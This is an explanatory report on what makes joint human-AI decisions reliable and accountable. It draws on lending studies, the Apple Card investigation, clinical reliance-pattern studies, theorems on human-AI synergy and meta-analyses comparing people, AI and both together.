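# What makes joint human-AI judgement in organisations reliable and accountable

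## What reliable and accountable joint judgement means

A joint judgement is a decision that draws on assessments by both a person and an AI system. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked for suspected disease, or a bank officer decides on a loan after seeing a model's recommendation. People who study or manage such decisions disagree about what makes them good. Some credit the judgement of capable individuals, others early and long use of the tools, and others the way an organisation arranges the work.

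### A loan officer and a recommendation

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese company that lends to small business owners. An AI model assesses each application using more than 20,000 variables and recommends approval or denial, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The officer may learn things in the meeting that the model lacks, for instance that the applicant's son will help with the payments, or that the applicant is the plaintiff, not the defendant, in a pending lawsuit.

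Whether the officer adds anything depends on what the joint result is compared with. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) distinguish augmentation, where the person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the person with AI does better than either alone. Other researchers call synergy complementarity. Suppose an officer alone would judge 80 of 100 applications correctly, the model alone 88, and the two together 84. The bank would have augmentation without synergy, and on accuracy alone it would do better to leave the officer out.

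At the Chinese company, the officers' decisions earned an average profit of about 13,150 yuan per loan, against an estimated 13,380 yuan on the model's terms. Officers did better than the model on 52% of loans, but some very poor results pulled their average down, so there was no synergy overall on this measure. The estimate is shaky because the model had recommended denying 61% of the loans that officers approved, and Chen and colleagues calculate the model's profit on those loans as if the company had lent anyway, on the model's terms. They see only approved loans, so they cannot count the good borrowers whom officers turned away. They also lack the decisions that the same officers would have made unaided, which a test of augmentation would need.

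Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. A loan officer relies on AI appropriately if they tend to accept its right advice and reject its wrong advice. A sensible loan can still fail, so a single default does not prove over-reliance, and researchers have to judge reliance over many cases. Tian Lu of Arizona State University, interviewed in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), described a field experiment in which the lender's algorithm was already highly accurate. The gains came from a small set of cases where human evaluators caught its mistakes, and evaluators who disagreed with it too often made decisions worse. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) states the same idea as a theorem: synergy can arise only if disagreements tend to be resolved in favour of whichever party is right.

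Human oversight means assigning people to monitor an AI system and to intervene or overrule it. The loan officer does this while also contributing a judgement of the applicant. But someone can oversee a system without assessing each case, by watching a stream of automated decisions and stepping in only when something looks odd.

### Reliability and accountability

The most obvious part of reliability is how often the decision is right. For a lender, that figure combines two kinds of error, approving a borrower who later defaults and rejecting one who would have repaid. ASU News reports that in Lu's experiment the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. A bank would miss that improvement if it looked only at its default rate.

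Reliability also includes how evenly errors fall across groups of people and how well decisions hold up when the AI gets worse, which can happen without any change to its code. From 2021 to mid-2023, the company that Chen and colleagues studied let its model decide every loan application. Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, which made the model less able to offset high risk with a high interest rate, and it began to reject so many applicants that the company's growth suffered. The company hired loan officers in response and gave them the final decision.

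Accountability requires that an identifiable person or body explain a decision and bear consequences for it. An organisation can do fairly well on reliability and badly on accountability, as the launch of the Apple Card in 2019 showed. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, set credit limits with a statistical model. A technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit was twenty times his wife's and that a customer service agent could not explain why. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also found poor transparency. Account holders had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms, and federal law required the bank to explain refusals but not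 the size of a limit.

Goldman Sachs was able to explain every disputed decision once the regulator asked, but its own customers got little explanation. The finding on reliability, that similar applicants received similar treatment, does not establish that the credit limits were correct.

Joint judgement can also be accountable without being reliable. Each loan officer at the Chinese company files a report on the decision, so there is always someone to ask about it. Yet officers added less profit, relative to the model's terms, when the borrower came from their own home town. If this pattern reflects favouritism, the reports did not prevent it.

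Efforts to improve reliability can weaken accountability. In an experiment described in *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real loans of $10,000. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers. Staff who behave this way may still make profitable decisions, but they will struggle to justify them to a rejected applicant.

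There is disagreement about where accountability should sit. In the ASU News interview, Lu places it with the whole decision-making system and asks banks to set rules for who may override the AI and when. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) holds that an AI system cannot bear responsibility and that people must sign off on consequential decisions. The two positions are compatible only if the bank's rules also name someone who answers for the result.

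### Three accounts of what matters most

*Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, emphasises capable individuals. Its central example is Diana, a senior bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible for a lending model's mistakes. The article argues that her bank can buy a better model next quarter more easily than it can buy her insight. Its main evidence is a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. It also presents experience as an asset, citing research in which the abilities behind high-stakes decisions peak between the ages of 55 and 60.

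The scan figures support the claim that skilled people can add something. They cannot show how much the same radiologists would have added under a different arrangement, or how much radiologists with less skill would have added under this one. According to the World Economic Forum article itself, automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output instead of doing one's own checks, affects experts as readily as novices.

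A different view is that good judgement about AI comes from using it, so organisations that start early pull ahead. Nilssen (2026) argues this in *There's No 'Right Time' to Adopt AI*, drawing on experience at DOXA Talent, a company with more than 800 team members. In this view, practice teaches people when to trust AI and when to challenge it, while teams that wait form their own habits without shared standards. Data from Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, are consistent with this idea. After controls for task, model and country, the success rate of conversations was about 4 percentage points higher for people who had signed up at least six months before the study. McCrory of Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), adds that the effect strengthens the longer people have used the model. But Claude rated the success of the conversations, and Anthropic acknowledges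 that early users may have differed from later ones from the start and that disappointed users drop out of the data.

Evidence about whole firms is less directly relevant. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) links AI investment to productivity growth through knowledge that firms acquire by doing, but productivity measures output, not whether decisions are correct. A survey of 1,735 executives, covered in IT Brief Australia's *AI early adopters gain edge as readiness gap widens* (2026), is relevant to control. The organisations furthest along with AI were more likely to report stronger oversight of its risks, although this relies on the executives' own accounts.

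The remaining account focuses on organisational design, meaning who does which task, in what order, and with what information, rewards and authority. For example, a person and an algorithm may split a decision into parts or each judge the whole of it. In a frequently cited case from chess, two amateurs using three computers won a 2005 tournament open to any combination of players and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) conclude that a really good process predicted success better than having the best players and the best program. However, this was only one tournament, and Kasparov's own explanation, quoted in War on the Rocks' *Weak Human, Strong Force* (2022), credits the winners' "skill at manipulating and 'coaching' their computers". This suggests that the players' skill also mattered, even if it was not skill at chess.

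In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) looks beyond interface design and argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people its decisions affect. She therefore argues that oversight is not a skill someone can carry unchanged from one workplace to another. Her argument is theoretical, drawing on sociology and organisational studies, and testing it would require a comparison of workplaces.

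These accounts overlap in practice. Nilssen describes a company that began with a committee, then set rules and trained its staff, all of which are organisational choices. The World Economic Forum article blames organisations for spending on models and neglecting the people who govern them. Gonzalez and colleagues treat expertise, training and the division of roles as parts of one framework, without ranking them. The accounts conflict only over which factor affects results more.

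### Two meanings of "depends more on"

The phrase can mean that a factor explains more of the variation between cases, or that changing the factor yields a larger improvement. These meanings can lead to opposite answers. Some invented figures illustrate this, giving the percentage of correct decisions by officers who use the same AI under two arrangements.

| | Officer sees the AI's advice first | Officer records a judgement first |
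|---|---|---|
| Less skilled officer | 76 | 84 |
| More skilled officer | 82 | 87 |

Suppose every officer at a bank sees the advice first. The less skilled officers score 76 and the more skilled score 82. Skill accounts for the entire difference, because the arrangement is the same for everyone. Yet switching to the other arrangement would raise their scores by 8 and 5 points respectively, while bringing a less skilled officer up to the higher skill level under the current arrangement would add 6. The better choice for the bank depends on how many officers of each kind it employs and what each change would cost.

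*Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) describes this problem in epidemiology. If everyone in a population has the same exposure to a necessary cause of a disease, studies comparing the sick with the healthy will miss that cause and find only what makes some people more susceptible. Even when exposure varies, a factor's share of the variance can be much smaller than its causal role. In an example from *Commonly used estimates of the genetic contribution to disease*, a gene variant accounts for 2.4% of the variance in disease risk but plays a causal part in 31% of cases, because a small shift in risk can push many people over the threshold for illness. *Diversity and its causes* retraces the geneticist Richard Lewontin's objection that any split of variance between genes and environment reflects the particular mix of both in the sample. A split between skill and work arrangement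 has the same weakness, so a study of one bank and a study of fifty banks could give very different shares even if both factors worked the same way.

The Chinese lending data contain an example of each meaning. For the first, Chen and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a statistical model's explanatory power among its variables. Cognitive constraints, such as complex applications and fatigue, account for about 33% of that power. Agency issues, meaning personal ties and pressure to meet targets, account for 18%, and soft information of the kind that officers gather in meetings accounts for 9%. The paper's introduction gives somewhat different percentages in the same order. Of the 33 points for cognitive constraints, 30 come from a single variable, whether the borrower already had loans elsewhere. That is a fact about the application, so the 33% is not good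 evidence that the officers' mental limits matter most. The analysis also controls for lasting differences between officers, so it does not measure how much general skill matters.

Assessing the second meaning requires a change to study, and the company made one in July 2024, when it began judging officers equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their past approvals. Loan quality had previously counted less explicitly. After the change, soft information was associated with larger gains over the model's terms, and most signs of agency problems weakened, but the harm associated with complexity and fatigue grew. This evidence is closer to what a manager wants to know, but the policy reached everyone at once, so anything else that changed in the second half of 2024 could have contributed. The analysis also tracks only how these associations shifted, not whether average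 profit rose.

### The ideal test

A better test would vary skill and work arrangement independently while holding the AI fixed. Researchers would first measure how well each officer decides without help, then group the officers by skill and randomly assign the members of each group to different arrangements. Everyone would judge the same past loans, with known outcomes, using the same version of the model. The researchers would also score the model alone, because they would need that score to tell synergy from augmentation.

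Comparing officers who already differ in skill gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning skill, because skilled officers may also be older or more confident. Researchers can't randomly assign years of experience, but they can randomly assign a training course. Testing the claim about early adoption requires varying a third factor, when teams receive the AI. Some randomly chosen teams would receive it months before the others, and all teams would later take the same test. The researchers would make the AI worse on some cases without warning, and they would compare errors across groups of applicants. They would measure accountability separately, for instance by checking whether officers can give an applicant the actual reasons for a decision and whether a reviewer can establish who made it.

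With results for every combination of skill and arrangement, the researchers could see whether the two factors interact. In the invented table, the better arrangement helps less skilled officers more than skilled ones. If an arrangement helped only experts, its benefit would depend on whom the bank employed, and a general ranking of whether skill or arrangement matters more would mean little.

Pooling existing studies cannot replace such an experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the characteristics of people, tasks and processes overlap across the studies they combine, so a process that appears to help may owe its result to something else about the experiments that used it. They therefore call for controlled experiments. Lu's study, as ASU News describes it, tested one design choice by varying whether loan evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons. Those who could see them disagreed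 with the algorithm about as often as the others but were better at choosing when to override it. Comparing the effect of this design choice with the effect of skill would require running the same test with weaker and stronger evaluators, and a common scale, such as cost, for comparing a redesigned screen with a year of training.

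## When a person and an AI together can beat either alone

Accuracy scores can show whether a person and an AI did better together than either did alone, but not how they reached that result, because accepting bad advice can lower a team's score as much as rejecting good advice. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Andrea Campagner, Federico Cabitza and Vincenzo Crupi therefore track whether the person, the AI and the final decision were right in each case. They use these records to derive conditions for synergy, which they apply to seven studies of clinicians.

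### Eight reliance patterns

The framework covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows an injury. Each case gets a three-digit code showing whether the person, the AI and the final decision, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0). In a case coded 101, the person was right before seeing the advice, the AI was wrong, and the final decision was right. Campagner and colleagues call the eight possible codes reliance patterns. The table lists them with the counts from a study in which 12 radiologists in Italy read knee MRI scans with help from a simulated AI.

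| Pattern | Person alone | AI | Final decision | Knee MRI decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 |
| 111 | right | right | right | 947 |

Pattern 010 is under-reliance and pattern 100 is over-reliance. In patterns 001 and 110, the final decision departs from an answer that the person and the AI shared, which happened in only 12 of the 1,548 knee decisions. Campagner and colleagues call the condition that this never happens Agreement. An organisation can enforce it by reopening only cases where the two answers differ.

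### The correction theorems

The joint decision is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Patterns 011 and 111 are on both lists, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Under Agreement, 001 and 110 never occur. The joint decision therefore beats the AI exactly when

Pr(101) > Pr(010),

where Pr is the share of all cases with that pattern. This is human correction: when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the AI is more often wrong than right. The same subtraction for the person's score leaves

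Pr(011) > Pr(100),

which is algorithmic correction: when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the person is more often wrong than right. Theorem 1 combines the two. Given Agreement, there is synergy if and only if both inequalities hold. If the AI is more accurate than the person to begin with, human correction is enough, since a joint decision that beats the better of the two also beats the worse.

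Theorem 4 drops the assumption of Agreement. Synergy then requires

Pr(101) − Pr(010) > Pr(110) − Pr(001) and Pr(011) − Pr(100) > Pr(110) − Pr(001).

The right-hand side is the net damage from abandoning shared answers, and each kind of correction has to outweigh it. In a study of spinal X-rays, seven orthopaedists abandoned a correct shared answer in 16 of 288 decisions and a wrong one in 10, a net loss of 6. Human correction gained a net 36 decisions (45 against 9) and algorithmic correction a net 33 (38 against 5), so the joint result beat both the orthopaedists and the AI by about nine percentage points or more. The study used only 12 images.

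Both theorems only restate "the joint decision is right more often" as a statement about disagreements, so they hold in any workplace, whatever the reasons for people's choices. For the same reason, they cannot show what makes a team good at settling disagreements.

A team can show appropriate reliance without synergy. Suppose that only the AI is right in 300 cases and only the person in 100, and that the person makes the correct final decision in 60% of each group. That counts as appropriate reliance, but the team gets 240 of these 400 cases right, while always following the AI would have got 300 right.

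### What the radiologists missed

In the knee study, the radiologists were right in 76% of decisions on their own and 77% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right in 80%. This is augmentation without synergy, because the AI's help raised the radiologists' accuracy by one percentage point, but always following its advice would have raised it by four.

Of the 1,548 joint decisions, 1,196 were right, but in 1,465 (94.6%) at least one of the two, the radiologist or the AI, had the right answer. That is the ceiling for any way of combining their answers that respects Agreement. No real team should expect to reach it, because that would require always knowing which of the two to believe. But the radiologists did poorly even by a modest standard. They disagreed with the AI in 507 decisions and settled 248 of those correctly (49%), about as well as if they had tossed a coin.

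Algorithmic correction held, because the radiologists switched from a wrong answer to a right one 46 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 21 times. Human correction failed, because they overruled the AI rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. They accepted the AI's advice in only 46 of the 284 cases in which it was right and they were wrong. To beat the AI with everything else unchanged, they would have needed to accept its advice in 93 of those cases, about a third.

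### The colonoscopy study

In a study of colonoscopy, by contrast, endoscopists and an AI did better together than either did alone. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, asked 21 endoscopists to classify 504 lesions from video clips, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it on screen. By the counts in Campagner and colleagues' table, the endoscopists alone were right in 77% of cases, the AI alone in 73% and the two together in 80%. In 87% of cases, at least one of the two was right alone. When the endoscopists and the AI disagreed, the endoscopists' final answer was right 69% of the time, compared with 49% for the radiologists.

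The display may have helped, because the AI's diagnosis could change from one video frame to the next and the endoscopists treated a steady diagnosis as a sign of confidence. When they had disagreed with the AI in the first session, they switched to its diagnosis 28% of the time if they rated its confidence as very low and 89% of the time if they rated it as very high. The AI was in fact more accurate when they rated its confidence higher. It was right in 67% of the cases rated very low and 91% of those rated very high.

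However, the 73% understates the AI's accuracy because it counts as errors all cases in which an endoscopist found the AI's output uncertain or did not notice it. Reverberi and colleagues report that the AI's accuracy was 85% without those cases, and 79% when a computer program interpreted the output and uncertain results still counted as errors. The joint result of 80% is barely synergy when compared with 79%. About 1,500 of the AI's roughly 2,870 "errors" were cases without clear advice, and an endoscopist who sticks to a diagnosis in such a case is not really correcting the AI. The endoscopists had also seen every clip once before they viewed it with the AI's help, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

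### Does a strong AI weaken human correction?

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and human correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". In their account, people rely too much on a strong AI and correct it less often, so the team loses the benefit of their knowledge.

Clinicians in the four failures rarely gave up right answers for wrong advice, so wrongly deferring was probably not the main problem. They wrongly kept their own answer (010) far more often than they wrongly deferred (100): 238 cases against 21 for knee scans, 102 against 12 for electrocardiograms (ECGs), 649 against 75 for bleeding in the gut and 350 against 61 for inflammation of the small bowel. The next table, calculated from the paper's counts, compares these four studies with the three that showed synergy, in percentages.

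| Study | Person | AI | Joint | At least one right | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Took up right advice after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 95 | 91 | 16 |
| ECG | 59 | 70 | 66 | 80 | 86 | 41 |
| Gut bleeding | 73 | 83 | 78 | 93 | 85 | 37 |
| Bowel inflammation | 78 | 81 | 80 | 90 | 85 | 34 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 95 | 78 | 34 |
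| Colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 87 | 64 | 77 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 95 | 90 | 81 |

In the failures, clinicians defended their right answers about as well as in the successes, or better, but they were bad at accepting good advice. Their reasons are a question for psychology, though these numbers fit stubbornness better than deference to the AI.

A simpler explanation for the split between the studies is also possible: clinicians who seldom change their minds end up about as accurate as they started. In the four studies without synergy, the AI's help raised clinicians' accuracy by one to seven points, too little to close the AI's initial lead of three to eleven points. In all three studies with synergy, the clinicians had started slightly ahead of the AI, so any improvement made them more accurate than either had been alone.

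Clinicians in the studies of bowel inflammation and ulcerative colitis treated advice in much the same way. In both, they took up right advice after a wrong answer about a third of the time, and they kept right answers against wrong advice 85% and 78% of the time. Only the colitis study had synergy. In that study, the clinicians alone were right in 635 cases and the AI alone in 519, while for bowel inflammation the figures were 397 and 534. Swapping the rates of keeping and taking up answers between the studies would not change which one had synergy. The colitis study also shows that synergy can occur without appropriate reliance, since its clinicians rejected right advice far more often than they accepted it.

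This weakens one of the paper's conclusions, that success depends less on the accuracy of the person and the AI than on how the team resolves disagreements. In this pair of studies, relative accuracy made the difference. But the seven studies cannot show how much the arrangement of work matters, because they all used nearly the same one, with clinicians judging first and receiving the advice afterwards. This is the problem Rose described, that comparing cases cannot reveal the effect of a cause they all share.

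Judging first also protects people from one form of the dominance trap, because someone who sees the AI's answer at the outset may look less carefully at the scan. That could not have affected the first judgements in these studies, and the data do not cover people who have worked with a strong AI for years, so a dominance trap may exist under those conditions. Seeing the AI's output early is not always harmful, however. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who used an AI while reasoning did about as well as those who judged first, and sometimes better.

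Five of the seven studies used simulated AI systems, which limits what we can learn from them about error patterns. Researchers choose which cases a simulated AI gets wrong, so they partly decide how often its errors coincide with a clinician's. In the ECG study, *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022), the researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 70% and made its first five answers correct so that readers would not start out distrusting it. A cardiologist wrote the explanations that readers believed came from the AI, and 40% of them were wrong or not fully relevant. The other two studies used real systems, on spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions. Both found synergy, but two studies are too few to draw a conclusion from.

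### Averaging independent judgements

So far, synergy has depended on someone picking the right answer when the person and the AI disagree. When the task is to estimate a number, the pair can do better than either alone without anyone knowing which estimate is closer. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, their average may be closer to the true number than either.

Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Ensembles*, explain this with an identity from statistics:

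error of the average = average individual error − diversity.

Error is the squared distance of an estimate from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance of the individual estimates from their mean. In one example, two people estimate the length of a pole that is 5 metres long. If they guess 5 and 6, diversity is 0.25 and the mean of 5.5 has an error of 0.25. That is lower than the average individual error of 0.5, but higher than the error of the person who guessed 5. If they guess 8 and 6, diversity rises to 1, but the error of the mean rises to 4 because both guesses are too high.

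Diversity between two judges helps only if their errors point in different directions often enough. If their estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, a plain average beats the better judge as long as the worse one's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. The more correlated the errors, the closer the judges must be in accuracy for averaging to help. The limit falls to about 1.4 at a correlation of 0.4, and to about 1.2 at 0.7.

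People and machines seem to make fairly different mistakes. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort distorted photographs into 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven". They estimated that the underlying confidence scores of a person and a program had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people or two programs. A statistical model that combined the answers of a person and a program could outperform both a pair of people and a pair of programs, which Steyvers and colleagues call complementarity. It did so only when the person and the program were similarly accurate.

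The model was also more accurate when it had more information than the two answers alone. On the most distorted photographs, it was right 64% of the time when given only the categories that the person and the program had chosen. With confidence ratings from both, and a correction for the categories that each tended to confuse, it was right 75% of the time. Part of that gain requires only asking people whether their confidence is low, medium or high.

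Confidence mattered even more in a test with language models. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, asked neuroscientists and three of Meta's Llama 2 models to tell the real abstract of a study from a version with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding a human's answer, weighted by confidence, improved every team of models. Without confidence ratings, teams with a human were no longer reliably better than teams of models alone. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the models that did best on this test, because a person may have nothing to add to a far more accurate model. Newer models have since overtaken Llama 2, so the result is stronger evidence for weighting answers by confidence than for people remaining useful in this task.

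The benefit of combining people and AI also depends on the type of question. *Collaboration between humans and AI improves the diagnostic process*, an article in the trade publication ICT&health, describes a Max Planck Institute for Human Development study that pooled diagnoses by doctors and five AI models for more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups helped most with open questions that had many possible answers, and less with yes-or-no decisions. One likely reason is that two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. With hundreds of possible diagnoses, a doctor and an AI that are both wrong will often name different diseases, so agreement between them is better evidence that they are right.

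Choudhary and colleagues argue that people and machines make different errors because people process information differently and have information that nobody has turned into data, such as a job candidate's manner in an interview. They propose that mixed teams are likely to do best when the AI has enough data to beat chance and people have enough private information to do the same. A loan officer who learns that an applicant's son will help with repayments has information of this kind. They also advise that neither party see the other's judgement before making their own, since that would make their errors more alike, and suggest that another person combine the two judgements. Their argument is theoretical, and they acknowledge that few organisations yet work this way.

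### What no fixed rule can guarantee

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, give conditions under which a person and an algorithm together cannot beat the better of the two alone. They divide cases into kinds and assume that, for each kind, the joint error lies between the person's and the algorithm's. The pair cannot beat the better party if the person's influence on the result is the same for every kind, because the average joint error must then lie between the two individual averages. It also cannot do so if one party is at least as good as the other for every kind.

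What remains is to give the person more influence where the person is relatively better. In a worked example, doctors grade the severity of a disease in two equally common kinds of case. They are off by 1.15 grades on the first kind and 0.35 on the second, and the algorithm is off by 0.2 and 0.8. On average the doctors are off by 0.75 and the algorithm by 0.5. If the doctors' judgement gets a weight of 25% on the first kind and 75% on the second, the joint error averages 0.45, which is synergy. With the same weights but more even abilities (1 and 0.5 for the doctors, 0.35 and 0.65 for the algorithm), the joint error is 0.53 and the algorithm does better alone. The general condition is

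(H − A) × average weight on the person < covariance of that weight with the person's relative advantage,

where H and A are the average errors of the person and the algorithm, and the algorithm is the better of the two overall. In the first example the left side is 0.125 and the right side 0.175. The difference, 0.05, is exactly the improvement over the algorithm.

Synergy of this sort can make decisions less fair. In the first example, the error on the second kind of case rises from 0.35 with doctors alone to 0.46 with the algorithm's help. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, synergy always leaves the error on at least one kind of case no lower than the unaided person's. If the kinds correspond to groups of patients or borrowers, better overall accuracy may mean more errors for one group.

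Their assumption excludes cases where errors cancel, making an average closer to the truth than either estimate. In those cases, a fixed 50–50 average of two numbers can still produce synergy. For yes-or-no decisions, even detailed forecasts don't guarantee it. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) assume that both parties give calibrated probabilities, so events they rate as 90% likely happen 90% of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into decisions will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule effectively always follows the same party. Campagner and colleagues describe this result as concerning rules based only on overall accuracy, but it is stronger because it covers rules that use a separate probability for every case.

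An invented example shows how this can happen. A bank has 64 loan applications and approves a loan if the average of the officer's and the model's forecasts of repayment is above 50%. In one half of the applications:

- 27 borrowers would repay. The model gives them 90% and the officer 100%.
- 2 borrowers would repay. The model gives them 100% and the officer 40%.
- 3 borrowers would default. The model gives them 90% and the officer 40%.

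In the other half, the numbers are the same but the officer and the model swap places. Both are perfectly calibrated, and each alone would make 5 mistakes in 64. Averaging their estimates would produce 6, because the average is 65% for every defaulter, so they all get loans. Following whichever is more confident would also produce 6.

Peng and colleagues leave one exception, which is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated party who is completely certain. The guarantee does not extend to a party who is 95% sure. An organisation could therefore let one party decide and allow the other to overrule only obvious errors. The theorem is also about the worst case, and a simple rule may work well in a particular workplace.

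Beyond that exception, a team needs either independent judgements or knowledge of how the two parties' forecasts jointly relate to outcomes. In the invented bank, every application with one forecast of 90% and one of 40% ended in default, so a rule that rejected those applications would make no mistakes. To find this rule, the bank would have to record the officer's own forecast, the model's forecast and the outcome for each loan. It cannot do so if officers see the model's forecast before forming their own, or if it never learns what would have happened to the borrowers it turned away.

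## What pooled experiments show about human-AI performance

Seven studies of clinicians are too few to show how often people and AI achieve synergy. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments by converting them to a common scale and averaging them. The largest one on this subject is AutoAnalysis, in which Vaccaro and colleagues repeat the search and the averaging as new papers appear. The October 26, 2026 run covers 420 papers on generative AI, such as chatbots. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

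### Hedges' g and the two estimates

The common scale is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants. If loan officers working alone get 70% of decisions right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and officers with AI average 75%, g is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

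Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine an experiment scored in percentages with one scored in minutes. However, g does not directly measure the practical size of a gain. If the officers' scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same improvement from 70% to 75% would give a g of 1.

AutoAnalysis updates the same researchers' earlier meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each effect size in the table is one value of g, and one experiment can have several.

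| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 run of AutoAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | mostly non-generative | generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

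In the invented bank with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 2026 figures imply that officers with AI would score about 5 points higher than officers alone, and 3.5 points lower than whichever of the two did better alone, the officers or the AI. The two meta-analyses agree despite sharing almost no studies, so the result is probably not peculiar to one generation of AI. Their confidence intervals for synergy overlap a good deal, and the 2026 figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments, so there is no clear sign that synergy has become rarer.

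The 2026 estimate of synergy is based on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most researchers who study generative AI do not report how the AI performs alone. The augmentation estimate of 0.53 may be somewhat too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

Both averages include tasks other than judgement. In the 2024 data, synergy was −0.27 for decisions and 0.19 for creative work such as writing, although the figure for creative work comes from 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

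### Who was better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for moderators, which are features of experiments associated with larger or smaller effects. The strongest moderator in their 2024 analysis was whether the person or the AI did better alone. Synergy averaged 0.46 where people did better and −0.54 where the AI did better. This seems to support the view that skill matters most.

However, people gained more from AI in the experiments where it was better than they were. Augmentation was 0.74 in those experiments and 0.40 where people were better, and AutoAnalysis found a difference in the same direction. As in the seven clinical studies, synergy was higher where people were ahead because any improvement on their own score counted as synergy. Their improvement of 0.40 is still substantial, and it could not arise if the joint result always fell between the human and AI scores.

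Relative ability also differs from individual skill. A loan officer who is better than the bank's model this year may be worse than its replacement next year, even if the officer's skill hasn't changed. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues compared experts with non-experts and found a synergy of −0.23 for both. It was −0.29 for crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, and −0.14 for other participants, but this difference was not statistically significant. Experts and non-experts mostly worked on different tasks with different AI systems, so these comparisons don't show that expertise is useless.

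Two popular design features, explaining the AI's output and showing its confidence, made no significant difference to synergy either. Synergy averaged −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and −0.12 when participants saw the AI's confidence and −0.29 when they did not. The results for generative AI are slightly different. In AutoAnalysis, explanations were associated with more augmentation, and crowdworkers benefited less than others, but augmentation can rise simply because people follow a good AI more often.

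The kind of answer mattered more. Synergy in 2024 was −0.53 for yes-or-no questions and 0.11 for questions with several categories, which fits the earlier point that two wrong answers are less likely to coincide when more wrong answers are possible. For numerical estimates it was −0.81, even though averaging two estimates can cancel errors. This may be because the AI was too far ahead of people in those experiments, where people with AI beat people alone by 0.91 but still fell 0.77 short of the AI.

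### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative ability with an experiment that used one interface for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, which would help them meet the correction conditions for synergy.

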